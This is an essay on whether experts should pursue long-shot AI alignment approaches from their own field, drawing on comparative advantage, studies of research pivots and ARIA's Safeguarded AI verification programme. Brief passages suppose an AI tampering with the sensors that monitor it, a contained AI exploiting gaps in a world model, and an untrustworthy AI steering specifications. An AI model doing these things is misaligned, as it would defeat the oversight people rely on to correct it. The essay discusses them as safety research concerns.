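# Comparative advantage as a reason to choose long-shot AI alignment research in one's own field

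## The argument that researchers should bet on their own field

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Irving and Lau (2026), in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, say more loosely that AI systems should do what humans want, and note that this leaves open which humans, on which subjects, and what counts as wanting. The text grew out of a talk that Irving, chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave in October 2025. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, identify three concepts of alignment in the machine-learning literature and argue that a measure that promotes one can work against another, partly because the concepts' supporters have different threats in mind. Two experts can therefore disagree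 about whether a project counts as alignment research before they discuss its chances of success.

Many alignment researchers study and train the kinds of AI systems that companies already build. They train models on human judgments of the models' answers, look for ways to use AI to help people supervise stronger AI (scalable oversight), and examine the internals of neural networks to learn how they work (mechanistic interpretability). Some people in and around alignment research expect all these approaches to fail once AI systems are far more capable than their makers.

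Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, offers one account of why it might fail. He compares alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. Newcomers who take on hard problems make no headway for months, then give up or lose their grants, while those who take on easy problems have something to show and keep getting funded. As this repeats across a field, most of the people left in it work on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. Wentworth assumes this has happened and does not try to prove it. He also grants that, on his model, the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

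### Why a pessimist might prefer a long shot

A long-shot bet, or moonshot, is a research approach with a small chance of success and a very large payoff if it succeeds. The case for taking one depends on its marginal value, meaning how much one more researcher raises the chance that at least one approach succeeds. For example, suppose a thousand people do mainstream work, each contributing equally, and that work has a 10% chance of solving the problem. One more person adds about 0.01 percentage points. If that person instead pursues a neglected approach with a 0.5% chance of success, they add 0.45 points, because the approach helps in the 90% of cases where the mainstream fails. If the mainstream has a 90% chance, one more person there adds 0.09 points, while the neglected approach adds only 0.05. Whether the same long shot is worth taking therefore depends on how likely the researcher thinks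 the mainstream is to succeed.

In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a player who is far behind stops trying to limit the damage and plans for the few draws that could still win, called "outs", however unlikely they are. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish (2022) recommended the same attitude to people who had read Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field, on how likely humanity is to fail at alignment. Ladish added that a player has to find a real out before playing to it, and that someone who has none should spend their time searching. He thought it legitimate to work on one of the several things that must all go right in any successful plan, even if the rest seems unlikely to come together.

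Some readers of his essay objected. One argued that a card player can count the winning cards, or "outs," left in the deck, but a researcher does not know whether a supposed out is real or how many others exist, and may destroy some without noticing. Another worried that a hundred people following the advice separately would often work against each other. The own-field argument is partly an attempt to answer this second objection.

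### The argument in premises

Several writers have made parts of the argument. Put together, it runs:

1. Expertise raises the chance of success. A long shot that draws on a field is likelier to come off in the hands of someone who knows that field well.
2. Switching is costly. An expert who moves into mainstream alignment work gives up years of training and starts again among people who have a long lead.
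3. The field needs variety. Nobody knows which approach will work, and most of the present effort goes into a few of them.
4. So each expert should bet on an approach from their own field.

In support of the claim about expertise, Wentworth reports that physicists who grasp the hard parts of alignment tend to see ways to make progress where other newcomers see none. He puts the skill required at roughly the level of a physics postdoc. This is his impression of people he has met, some of them at a theory conference, and it supports a narrower claim than the argument requires. Wentworth credits general ability and technical knowledge, and he wants physicists to work on the core problems of alignment, which is different from wanting an approach built out of physics. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* reports the opposite impression, that pointing people at the problem just doesn't seem to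 work, though neither source gives figures.

It seems like common sense that researchers lose something by switching fields, and *Comparative advantage in the talent market* treats it that way, saying that a big career change suits someone starting out better than someone already experienced in a field. How much scientists in general lose by switching is an empirical question.

The claim about variety has more evidence behind it. Irving and Lau estimate that all alignment research to date amounts to a few thousand person-years, most of it spent on a handful of approaches. They reason that a newcomer's approach is therefore more likely to change the field than it would be in a mature one, and they note that in theoretical computer science a single idea has more than once made a seemingly impossible problem easy. In *Brain enthusiasts in AI safety* (2022), two writers trained in neuroscience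 and cognitive science, who sign as Sam and Jan, ranked researchers by their number of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment work, and looked up what each had studied. Almost all had a background in computer science, mathematics or physics. The ranking misses researchers who don't post on the forum, so it may exaggerate the field's uniformity.

In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) draw on immunology and cybersecurity to argue for what they call strategic diversity. They say developers should combine methods of aligning models and detecting misalignment that work on unrelated principles, because methods that are too similar can all miss the same fault and so seem to succeed. They focus mostly on the defences around a given model. Applying their argument to the whole research field is a further step, but a natural one, because developers can only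 combine methods that already exist.

The whole argument was in use by the end of 2023, when AE Studio, a software consultancy of about 150 people that also works on brain-computer interfaces, announced that it would pursue neglected approaches to alignment, particularly where it had a "comparative advantage". The first of its ten ideas was to work out how human brains produce empathy and other social behaviour, and to build AI systems that work similarly. The company admitted that it was probably not the best group to pursue all ten. Individuals reason in the same way. *My research agenda and work* describes an alignment programme based on about 23 years of experience in computational cognitive neuroscience. It draws on that background to predict how language models might acquire more human-like mental capacities and where they would then go wrong.

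AE Studio supported the variety premise with a formula. If n approaches have chances p₁, p₂, … pₙ of success, and each succeeds or fails independently of the rest, then the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances of failing, and

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If 100 approaches each have a 1% chance of success, the model gives about a 63% chance that at least one works. With 1,000 approaches, the chance is over 99%. The company called the model highly simplified, and its output is sensitive to an input that nobody can measure. If each approach has a 0.01% chance instead of 1%, a difference no expert could detect by introspection, the chance that at least one of 100 works falls to about 1%. The formula therefore gives a reason to make many bets only to someone who already believes that each has a non-negligible chance.

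### Personal fit and plausible directions

The best-known career advice in AI safety seems to favour the own-field argument. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo (2023) tells people who want to make artificial general intelligence safe to choose among kinds of work primarily by personal fit, a mix of what they are really good at and what they really enjoy. He thinks that for most pairs of jobs, the gap between a great fit and a mediocre one "swamps" every other difference in impact.

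But the jobs he has in mind are research, engineering, operations, politics and communications. His advice doesn't include telling a topologist to work on a topological approach to alignment. He ranks research directions by promise, with scalable oversight, mechanistic interpretability and alignment theory at the top, and names several others that he thinks newcomers overrate. He warns that most directions will fail, and he tells researchers to look hard for the core intuition that explains why theirs should succeed, since mathematics or a complicated algorithm can hide the lack of one. He also thinks moving into mainstream work is easier than outsiders suppose. Physicists and mathematicians often expect to need years of theory, he says, when first-year undergraduate mathematics and an ability to code are enough to start on deep learning.

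Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher who favours a theory of how AI systems represent the world, argues that researchers should first form a view of the threat, how AI systems work and how each approach is supposed to help, then rule out the directions that fail on that view. Fit is only one consideration in choosing among the rest. He reasons that someone who picks an irrelevant direction because it suits them will have no impact, whereas someone who works at a disadvantage on a direction that can succeed still contributes something, and may find retraining easier than expected. He adds that a direction isn't worth pursuing just because few people work on it, and gives searching the Bible for insights into alignment as an example.

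Both men put the merits of an approach ahead of the researcher's talent for it. But the person best placed to judge a brain-based approach is usually a neuroscientist, whose training also shapes what seems plausible. Sam and Jan acknowledged this problem in a pessimistic case that they wrote alongside their optimistic one. In the pessimistic case, a background in neuroscience is not enough to contribute, and the expert may see every problem as one that neuroscience can solve. In the optimistic case, they told the same reader to learn a little coding and vocabulary but not spend long on it, because "Your comparative advantage lies elsewhere."

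### Absolute and comparative advantage

Comparative advantage has an exact meaning in economics, but people who make the own-field argument tend to rely on the term's authority without applying its conditions. A person has an absolute advantage at a task if they do it better than someone else, and a comparative advantage if they give up less other work to do it. In an example from Gregory Mankiw's economics textbook, the basketball player LeBron James could mow his lawn in two hours or spend them filming a commercial for $30,000. His neighbour Kaitlyn would need four hours to mow it, in which she could otherwise earn $50. James has the absolute advantage at mowing, but Kaitlyn has the comparative advantage because she would give up much less income, so she should mow the lawn.

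A reader quoted the passage in a comment on West's (2022) essay *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*. The essay begins with a mistake West often saw in job candidates, who reasoned that because they were the best in the world at tuning their employer's obscure database, they should keep doing it. West answered that they had considered the supply of their skill but not the demand for it. The world may have more use for a mediocre graphic designer in one place than for the best database engineer in another.

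The same gap arises in alignment research, as two imaginary researchers show. One is an expert in formal methods (techniques for proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification), and the other is a neuroscientist. Each can work on a verification bet, which would use such proofs to make AI systems safe, or on a brain-based bet, which would copy in AI systems whatever makes people care about one another. The formal-methods expert has a 4% chance of success on the verification bet and a 3% chance on the brain-based bet. The neuroscientist's chances are 1% and 2%, respectively.

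The formal-methods expert has the absolute advantage on both bets. But for each percentage point of chance gained on the brain-based bet, this expert gives up one and a third points on verification, while the neuroscientist gives up only half a point. The neuroscientist therefore has the comparative advantage on the brain-based bet. If each works in their own field, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (0.96 × 0.98), or 5.9%. If they swap, it is 1 − (0.97 × 0.99), or 4.0%, so the own-field argument is correct so far.

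Now suppose that the brain-based bet is much less promising than it looked. The chances of success on verification stay the same, but those on the brain-based bet fall to 0.4% for the formal-methods expert and 0.2% for the neuroscientist. By choosing the brain-based bet, the formal-methods expert now gives up a chance on verification that is ten times as high, and the neuroscientist gives up one that is five times as high. The neuroscientist still has the comparative advantage in brain-based work, but should leave it for verification.

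| Who works on what | Brain-based chances of 3% and 2% | Brain-based chances of 0.4% and 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Each in their own field | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Each in the other's field | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Both on verification | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Both on the brain-based bet | 4.9% | 0.6% |

Comparative advantage is a rule for dividing up tasks that all need doing, such as mowing the lawn. Comparing the two researchers' skills cannot show whether anybody has to pursue a brain-based approach to alignment.

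The argument for long shots treats the approaches as alternatives, any one of which might be enough. Comparative advantage would be a better guide if safety needed both pieces of work, say a proof that an AI system meets its specification and an account from neuroscience of what the specification should contain. The chance of success would then be the product of the two chances. On the less promising figures, that is 4% × 0.2%, or 0.008%, if each researcher stays in their own field, and 0.4% × 1%, or 0.004%, if they swap. If both work on verification, it is zero. When two tasks must both succeed, dividing them by comparative advantage always gives the larger product, because the inequality that makes it larger is the same one economists use to define comparative advantage.

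In *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, a 2018 article from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd reaches a similar conclusion about jobs. He uses "comparative advantage" a little differently from economists, to mean the job in which a person does the most good once others can adjust to the choice. He finds that this differs from the job they would pick on their own mainly when each extra person in a role adds less than the one before, or when roles depend on each other. The others must also respond. In an example with two roles that each have room for one person, Carlie would produce 7 units of good in outreach and 2 in research, and Dave would produce 4 and 1. Dave should do the research, even though Carlie is better at it both in absolute terms and relative to outreach, because 7 + 1 is more than 4 + 2. But if Dave insists on outreach,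 Carlie would do more good by taking the research job. An expert who bets on their own field and trusts the community to cover the rest, as Sam and Jan encourage their readers to do, is relying on colleagues to notice and adjust.

The calculations for alternative bets above assume that each researcher's effort succeeds or fails independently. The chance that everyone fails is then the product of each researcher's chance of failure, so each person minimizes it by choosing the work where they are most likely to succeed, whatever anyone else does. Under this assumption, comparative advantage plays no part. Neither does variety, since two people on one approach contribute as much as two people with the same chances on different approaches.

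In practice, a second researcher on verification may repeat the first one's work or get stuck at the same obstacle, and bets from different fields can also share a condition that must hold for any of them to succeed. Suppose the neuroscientist could succeed at verification only in cases where the formal-methods expert would have succeeded anyway. The pair's chance on verification is then 4.0% instead of 5.0%, and even the weak brain-based bet is a better use of the neuroscientist's time, since it brings their combined chance to 4.2%. The two choices are equally good when about a fifth of the neuroscientist's possible successes on verification fall in cases where the other researcher fails.

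## Whether researchers do better inside their own field

The own-field argument assumes that experts do worse research when they leave their field. Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, using more than 25 million papers from a 45-year period, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists face ‘pivot penalty’ for changing research focus* (2025). They also ran a parallel analysis of patents.

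To measure how far a researcher has moved, Hill and colleagues compared the journals that a new paper cites with the journals that its author had cited before. If **a** lists the share of the new paper's references that go to each journal, and **b** lists the shares in the author's earlier work, then

pivot size = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. A pivot size of 0 means the same mix of journals as before, and 1 means no journals in common. For example, an author who used to split references evenly between two neuroscience journals, and now splits them evenly between one of those and a machine-learning journal, would score 0.5.

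Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations for its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. This gap appears in almost every field and has grown over the past five decades.

Hill and colleagues tested whether researchers who change fields lose impact only because their work was already going badly. They looked at scientists who had a reason to move that they had not chosen, such as the retraction of someone else's paper they had relied on, and found that these scientists lost impact too. Many others turned to COVID-19 research during the pandemic, and the further it was from their earlier work, the worse their COVID-19 papers did. Times Higher Education reported that even the extreme interest in the virus did not make up for the citations lost by switching.

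The pandemic is a fair comparison for alignment, since both are urgent problems that draw in people trained in other fields. But the size of the pivot depends on how the newcomer approaches the problem. An aerosol physicist who studied how the virus travels through air could keep citing much of the literature they already knew, while one who took up epidemiology could not. Likewise, a brain-based approach to alignment is a smaller pivot for a neuroscientist than scalable oversight is. If the penalty carries over to alignment, it is a reason to prefer the smaller pivot.

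In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the paper praised the data but questioned the use of journals instead of fields and thought the benefits of pivoting needed more exploration. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result. If work in a new field takes longer to bring rewards, a researcher's first papers there will make the move look worse than it was.

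*Become a better you* (2021) seems to suggest the opposite. It compares scientists' later papers with their own earlier ones and finds that the more they changed direction, the more their citations per paper rose. This may be because scientists move into popular fields, where everybody's papers get more citations, or because people whose early work drew little notice have more reason to move and more room to improve. Hill and colleagues avoid the problem of popular fields by comparing each paper with others from the same field and year, so their result is the better guide to how much a move reduces a paper's impact. Still, both results could be true if moving mainly hurts the first few papers afterward.

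Lost expertise may also be only part of the disadvantage of changing fields. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes were less likely to get in if they wanted to change discipline, even though they had not yet built up the knowledge and contacts that established scientists lose by moving. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of this disadvantage, but the evidence is only suggestive. Those who changed discipline and got in were less likely to graduate, so the selectors' doubts had some basis. For experts such as the mathematicians now moving into AI safety, a collaborator established in the field may make the move easier without making up for missing training.

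### Outsiders in problem-solving contests

In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010) found that distance from a problem's field can help people solve it. They studied InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solving scientific problems, most of which their own laboratories had already failed to solve. Anyone could enter. Entrants worked separately, and the companies judged the solutions without knowing who had sent them.

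The sample covered 166 problems from 26 firms, with an average prize of about $30,000. More than 14,000 people downloaded at least one full problem statement, and 993 submitted a solution. The companies declared 49 problems solved and paid 59 people. Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed everyone who had submitted a solution and got 320 usable replies, 39 of them from winners. They asked respondents how far the problem was from their expertise, on a scale where 1 meant inside it, 4 meant at its boundary, and 7 meant outside it.

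After adjusting for who chose to enter, they found that each step away from the solver's own field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. This effect is small, and the evidence for it is weak. The result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), and missed it (p = 0.11) when they left out the 36 respondents who had worked in teams. The average respondent scored 2.9, which is closer to the inside of their field than to the outside. The study therefore mostly covers people near the edge of their expertise and provides little evidence about those far beyond it.

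The winners' methods are more informative. In one case, a company's toxicologists and outside consultants could not explain a pathology found in their research. A protein crystallographer solved it with methods routine in her field. In another case, a company wanted a way to deliver a food-grade polymer and received four successful solutions that worked by different mechanisms. They came from an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agribusiness, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin and an industrial scientist, who each used an approach from their own background. In the survey, 72.5% of winners said they had built at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed.

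So the winners had brought their existing expertise to the problems. Under the own-field argument, a neuroscientist or mathematician would do much the same, applying the tools of their field to a problem that other people have defined. The finding doesn't support the idea that an outsider does better by starting again with the tools that insiders already use.

### The best of many attempts

Part of the difference between the two studies comes from what they count. A contest pays only for the best of many attempts, whereas a career is a single attempt, and the researcher has to live with its failures. A group that usually does worse can still win contests if its results vary more. Suppose insiders' solutions score 50 on average with a standard deviation of 10, outsiders' score 40 with a standard deviation of 20, and both follow a normal distribution. If solving the problem takes a score of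 80, an insider has about a 0.13% chance and an outsider about 2.3%. If everyone works independently, the chance that at least one person solves it is about 13% with a hundred insiders and 90% with a hundred outsiders.

It would be a mistake, however, to rest the whole explanation on variation. Hill and colleagues counted hits, which are already unusually successful papers, and researchers who had moved a long way produced fewer of them. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, students who had changed discipline were also no more likely than others to achieve exceptional impact. Outsiders might still do better at an even higher level of success, such as solving a problem that no one else could, but neither study shows this.

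Self-selection probably explains more. On average, 241 people read the details of each InnoCentive problem and about 10 submitted a solution. A crystallographer who saw no use for crystallography in a problem could close the page after a few minutes. Jeppesen and Lakhani warn that people who judged themselves very far from a problem may never have entered, and that the advantage of distance might turn into a disadvantage at still greater distances. Unlike InnoCentive solvers, a scientist who changes field often has to commit before finding out whether their tools fit.

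The alignment field as a whole can benefit from many long-shot bets, because one success could be enough and most failures do little harm beyond the time and money spent. But each bet can take a researcher years, whereas InnoCentive's contest entrants spent an average of 43 hours on a solution, and even there only about 6% of those who submitted anything ever won. The field may therefore be right to want outsiders to try, even though each of them should expect to fail. An expert can get some of the benefit of self-selection by spending a few weeks checking whether a tool fits a specific alignment problem before giving up other work.

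### The streetlight objection

That check is only useful if the expert has picked a problem that matters. People tend to work on problems that suit their tools, and these may not be the hard ones. Wentworth makes this complaint about mainstream research in *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 postmortem that likens alignment researchers to a drunk searching under a streetlight. It applies at least as well to an expert who already has specialist tools.

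Wentworth gives eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when humans cannot check, as an example of a hard problem that newcomers abandon. His example of easier work that keeps its funding is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He thinks a newcomer can get tangible results on debate without making progress on anything likely to decide whether alignment succeeds.

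Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. Carol, an imaginary newcomer, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it, which would hide the faults they need to correct. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to start and turns back to something easier. She finds a justification only afterwards, perhaps that the easier problem is a useful step or that future AI systems will deal with the hard one. Wentworth thinks arguing with her is futile because she will find another justification. He would rather recruit people who can see a way into the hard problem, and he would keep them mostly apart from the existing field so that they don't absorb its habits.

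Wentworth's remedy and the own-field argument both depend on people applying what they already know to a new problem. He has explained that people usually find a way into a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something familiar and borrowing the tools that worked there. But an expert can also make a problem look familiar by leaving out whatever the tools cannot handle. Carol notices that she is stuck, while an expert with many tools may never notice, because there is always a theorem to prove or an experiment to run. Wentworth's test is whether a piece of work would still matter once the rest of the problem had been solved, and an expert could apply it to an own-field bet before starting.

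One reviewer of Wentworth's postmortem argued that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible prioritization by tractability, and that most of the essay is a man who likes physics-style approaches complaining about other people's taste. Another admired his description of the problem but thought researchers could do excellent work by following curiosity and well-developed taste, without aiming directly at a solution. Researchers who avoid streetlighting also risk spending years on a supposedly central problem that turns out to be irrelevant or hopeless. Theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so newcomers who take Wentworth's advice to face them still won't know where to look.

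The tractability reply is correct if work in a researcher's own field might help with alignment. The drunk in the streetlight story is wrong to search under the light because he knows he lost his keys in the park.

### Overrating a skill and overrating a field

An expert's estimate of a long shot combines two judgments, which can be wrong separately:

chance of success = chance that the approach can work at all × chance that this researcher makes it work, if it can.

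Training in a field raises a researcher's chance of making its approach work, but it doesn't make the approach more relevant to alignment. Suppose a neuroscientist thinks there is a 10% chance that a brain-based approach can work, and a 5% chance that she would be the one to make it work if it can. Her overall chance is 0.5%. She gives mainstream research a 40% chance of being able to work, but thinks she would have only a 0.5% chance of making the decisive contribution if it can, so her overall chance there is 0.2%. The brain-based approach looks better because she is ten times as effective in her own field. But if that approach has less than a 4% chance of being able to work, she should choose mainstream research, even if she is right about her skill.

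Experts have made this kind of mistake about AI before. One reader of Wentworth's postmortem recalled that some language-processing specialists insisted neural networks learned only the surface of language and missed its essence. They knew a great deal about language but misjudged how much their theories mattered for building systems that could use it.

The pivot study can help correct experts who expect to do as well in a distant field as in their own, because it shows how millions of earlier papers fared. It cannot show whether experts overrate the importance of their field, because it measures success by citations, and the researchers who cite a paper may share its author's assumptions about what matters. A group of specialists could cite one another for decades while contributing nothing to alignment. Citations are also among the visible signs of progress that, according to Wentworth,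 keep people working on easy problems. A scientist who moves towards a more important problem may do more good even while losing citations.

A solution had to be both relevant and well executed to win on InnoCentive, so the companies could reject entries that failed in either way. But Jeppesen and Lakhani could not tell whether a losing entry was irrelevant or poorly executed, and most people who saw no use for their field had dropped out before submitting anything. The method also depends on a clear test of success, which Jeppesen and Lakhani consider essential for any contest of this kind.

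Neither study measured alignment research, where there is no agreed test for whether a method will keep working on AI systems more capable than their makers. A crystallographer who wrongly thought crystallography was relevant to toxicology would have lost about a week and received a rejection, but an alignment researcher who makes the same kind of mistake could publish steadily for a whole career without correcting it.

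## Formal methods and the Safeguarded AI programme

Formal methods have a clear test of success, which alignment research mostly lacks. A proof checker is a small program that goes through a proof step by step and either accepts or rejects it. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), aimed to use this test to make powerful AI safe. ARIA asked category theorists and verification experts to help by doing more work in their own fields, which makes the programme a large trial of the own-field argument.

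### From a model to a checked proof

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, doubted that testing could show a very capable AI system to be safe. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) reasoned that such a system might exploit situations beyond human experience, which no tester would think to try. He noted that even Go programs far stronger than any human have surprising weaknesses. A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, including those nobody has imagined. But he thought that formally verifying a fully general AI might be impossible, so he proposed having it produce narrower systems that people could verify.

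The design has four steps:

1. People write a mathematical model of the part of the world where the system will operate.
2. They write a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. It might set an upper limit on the probability of some harm, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing.
3. An AI proposes a system, such as a controller for a machine, together with a certificate: a proof that the controller, operating in the modelled world, meets the specification.
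4. A checker examines the certificate, and only a system that passes goes into use.

Nobody has to trust the AI in the third step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates nonsense when writing proofs about software, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. The scheme works because many proofs that are hard to find are easy to check.

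For example, imagine a battery that steadies the frequency of a small power grid. The frequency should stay within 0.5 Hz of 50 Hz. Let x be the current deviation. An AI proposes a controller that removes half of the deviation every second, while changes in supply and demand add a disturbance w, which the model limits to 0.2 Hz in either direction:

next x = 0.5x + w, where |w| ≤ 0.2.

The specification is that |x| never exceeds 0.5. The certificate is a one-line proof that a grid starting inside this safe range never leaves it. If |x| is at most 0.5 now, a second later it is at most 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.45. The checker can confirm this arithmetic without any information about how the AI came up with the controller.

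A real grid has far more variables, and its controller might be a neural network. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann doubts that anyone could find an ordinary written-out proof for such a system. She proposes instead to train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. Training it may take a great deal of computing, but checking it should still take comparatively little.

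### What the proof leaves out

Suppose a large wind farm joins the grid after the engineers have written their model, and disturbances can now reach 0.3 Hz. Three of these in a row, all in the same direction, take the deviation from 0 to 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525 Hz, which is outside the safe range. The proof was valid, but only for a grid without the wind farm. With a model that included the wind farm, the checker would have rejected this controller, and the AI could have offered a stronger one. A controller that removes 70% of the deviation every second would pass, since 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 is again 0.45.

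The specification can fail even if the model is perfect. This one covers only frequency, so a controller could meet it by cutting off a whole district whenever demand rises. The engineers could forbid all disconnections, but then the AI might find no controller that it can prove safe in an emergency. Somebody has to decide how much disconnection is acceptable and who should bear it, because a theorem can't settle that. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* makes the general point that a proof gives assurance that an implementation matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the world.

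Ammann's design includes some protection against a bad model. A monitor compares what happens with what the model allows, and a backup controller can take over if the two don't match. On the example grid, the monitor would detect the first 0.3 Hz disturbance two seconds before the frequency left the safe range. That helps if two seconds is long enough and the backup controller is safe in conditions that the main model got wrong. The monitor doesn't protect against a bad specification, because a district without power is consistent with the model.

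*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* compares the design with the calculations that structural engineers use to estimate tolerances in bridges and buildings, and observes that the design is supposed to go far beyond them. Engineers have long worked with imperfect models, but bridge engineers know roughly which loads matter. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a very capable AI could affect people, and an AI that searches through millions of possible controllers may find the ones that exploit whatever the modellers left out.

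Ammann recognises that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on specifications and assumptions, and she is funding tools to help people examine them. She also wants humans and AI systems to write them together. This collaboration is probably unavoidable for anything as complicated as a national grid, but it gives an untrustworthy AI some influence over the only part of the process that the proof checker cannot verify.

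### The programme ARIA first planned

Dalrymple had spent five years developing this vision, after a career in software that included co-inventing the cryptocurrency Filecoin. In his 2023 case for the research area, he noted that fewer than 0.4% of papers at the top AI conferences mentioned mathematical proof or similar methods. He presented this as an opening for new people and money, which is the variety premise of the own-field argument.

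The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. It originally had three technical areas. The first would create the mathematical languages and software for writing models, specifications and certificates. The second would develop machine learning to produce them, and the third would apply the results in fields such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

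ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists the researchers who joined the theoretical part of the first area. Many of them work in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures by how they relate and fit together. David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK, Sam Staton of Oxford and Fabio Zanasi of University College London all led category theory projects. Alessandro Abate of Oxford and Mirco Giacobbe of Birmingham worked on certificates. ARIA also funded Vanessa Kosoy, whose project on learning-theoretic AI safety was closer to existing alignment theory. ARIA wanted the group to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the new languages.

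Engineers describe systems with differential equations, circuit diagrams, models of random processes and many other notations, and a power grid may need several at once. Ammann's thesis treats all of these as diagrams in the category theorist's sense, which would let people express them in one language and combine proofs about the parts of a system into a proof about the whole. She compares this ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, which database software has been built on ever since. If she is right, the category theorists are doing something that other experts could not easily do. The comparison also suggests that results could take a long time, since the ecosystem around Codd's model had to be built after the model itself.

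In June 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) call for proposals offered £18 million for the machine-learning area to a single organisation, which would run from the beginning of 2026 to the end of the programme. The organisation had to be a non-profit based in the UK, with world-class cybersecurity and at least £3.6 million promised from other sources. Universities could take part only through a separate body. The call described a secure facility that would contain frontier AI and release only narrower applications with mathematical guarantees.

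### The change of direction

Applications closed on 1 October 2025, and ARIA had planned to notify the winner in mid-November. On 28 November it announced there would be no winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway. He told colleagues he would more likely than not select nobody, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop.

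This is an argument about marginal value. A specialised non-profit would have added little to work that AI companies were about to do with far more money, but those companies were not about to build a general language for mathematical models of the world. ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools. Dalrymple expected companies to use the tools in training too, because a proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests. He called this a win for both sides. It also means the programme may make frontier AI more capable, which a pessimist about alignment might consider a drawback.

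ARIA then announced on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the programme's applications would concentrate on cybersecurity, and that a planned second round of projects on physical systems would not go ahead. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than general-purpose chat. That plan depended on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considered false. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, took over as director.

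Ammann's May 2026 thesis gives two reasons for the new direction. AI had progressed faster than expected, and a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by enabling many AI agents to produce verified software and, later, verified control systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page invites teams to build security-critical software in eight-week sprints, with a separate team attacking each verified system. *Can we secure AI with formal methods (2025)*, an issue of a newsletter on guaranteed safe AI, the wider research area that includes ARIA's design, announced that the newsletter was also turning towards AI security.

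### Two readings of the change

On a favourable reading, the programme moved to an area where its expertise gets results. Formal methods already had a success in cybersecurity. In HACMS, a project at the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. Security work also gives quick feedback, because it is clear whether an attack has succeeded.

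Better security can also help with AI risk. *AI Security Priorities (2026)* ranks the verification of security properties ninth in importance on its agenda, arguing that securing only what people can formally define would still leave AI agents far fewer weaknesses to exploit. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* quotes a researcher in AI control, which tries to prevent harm from AI systems even if they are misaligned. The researcher's "survival plan" relied heavily on SSH, a standard program for logging in to remote computers, and they wanted someone to make sure it wasn't broken.

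On an unfavourable reading, the programme has moved away from the problem that justified it. Dalrymple's 2023 document cited warnings of human extinction from leading researchers and chief executives, along with an admission that nobody knew how to steer a superintelligent AI. A verified firewall may keep a hostile AI out of a water system, but it does not steer the AI, which will go on looking for another way to do harm. The programme once offered an alternative in case alignment methods failed. Ammann's own list of open questions includes whether those methods will keep working as AI advances, and whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

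The second reading seems closer to the truth, with one qualification. Even the original design would only have made the contained AI's intentions matter less, by refusing anything that came without a proof. It would not have made the AI pursue what its developers intended. ARIA gave up the hope that this would become the normal way to deploy powerful AI, and most of the potential benefit depended on that. The same experts now use the same skills on work that is more likely to succeed but would bring a smaller benefit. That may well be a good use of £59 million, but someone who joined because they expected mainstream alignment to fail is no longer working on the long shot they chose.

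### What verification experts still add

Alastair Donaldson's career shows how much AI has changed the prospects of verification. He worked mainly on formal methods from 2003 to 2015. When he was a postdoc at Oxford, a colleague told him, "if you want to have impact, change field". Around 2014 he turned to fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzing offered no guarantees, but it found real bugs in very large programs, and Google bought the company he founded. In 2026 he was back in formal methods with Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to build verified software for running language models.

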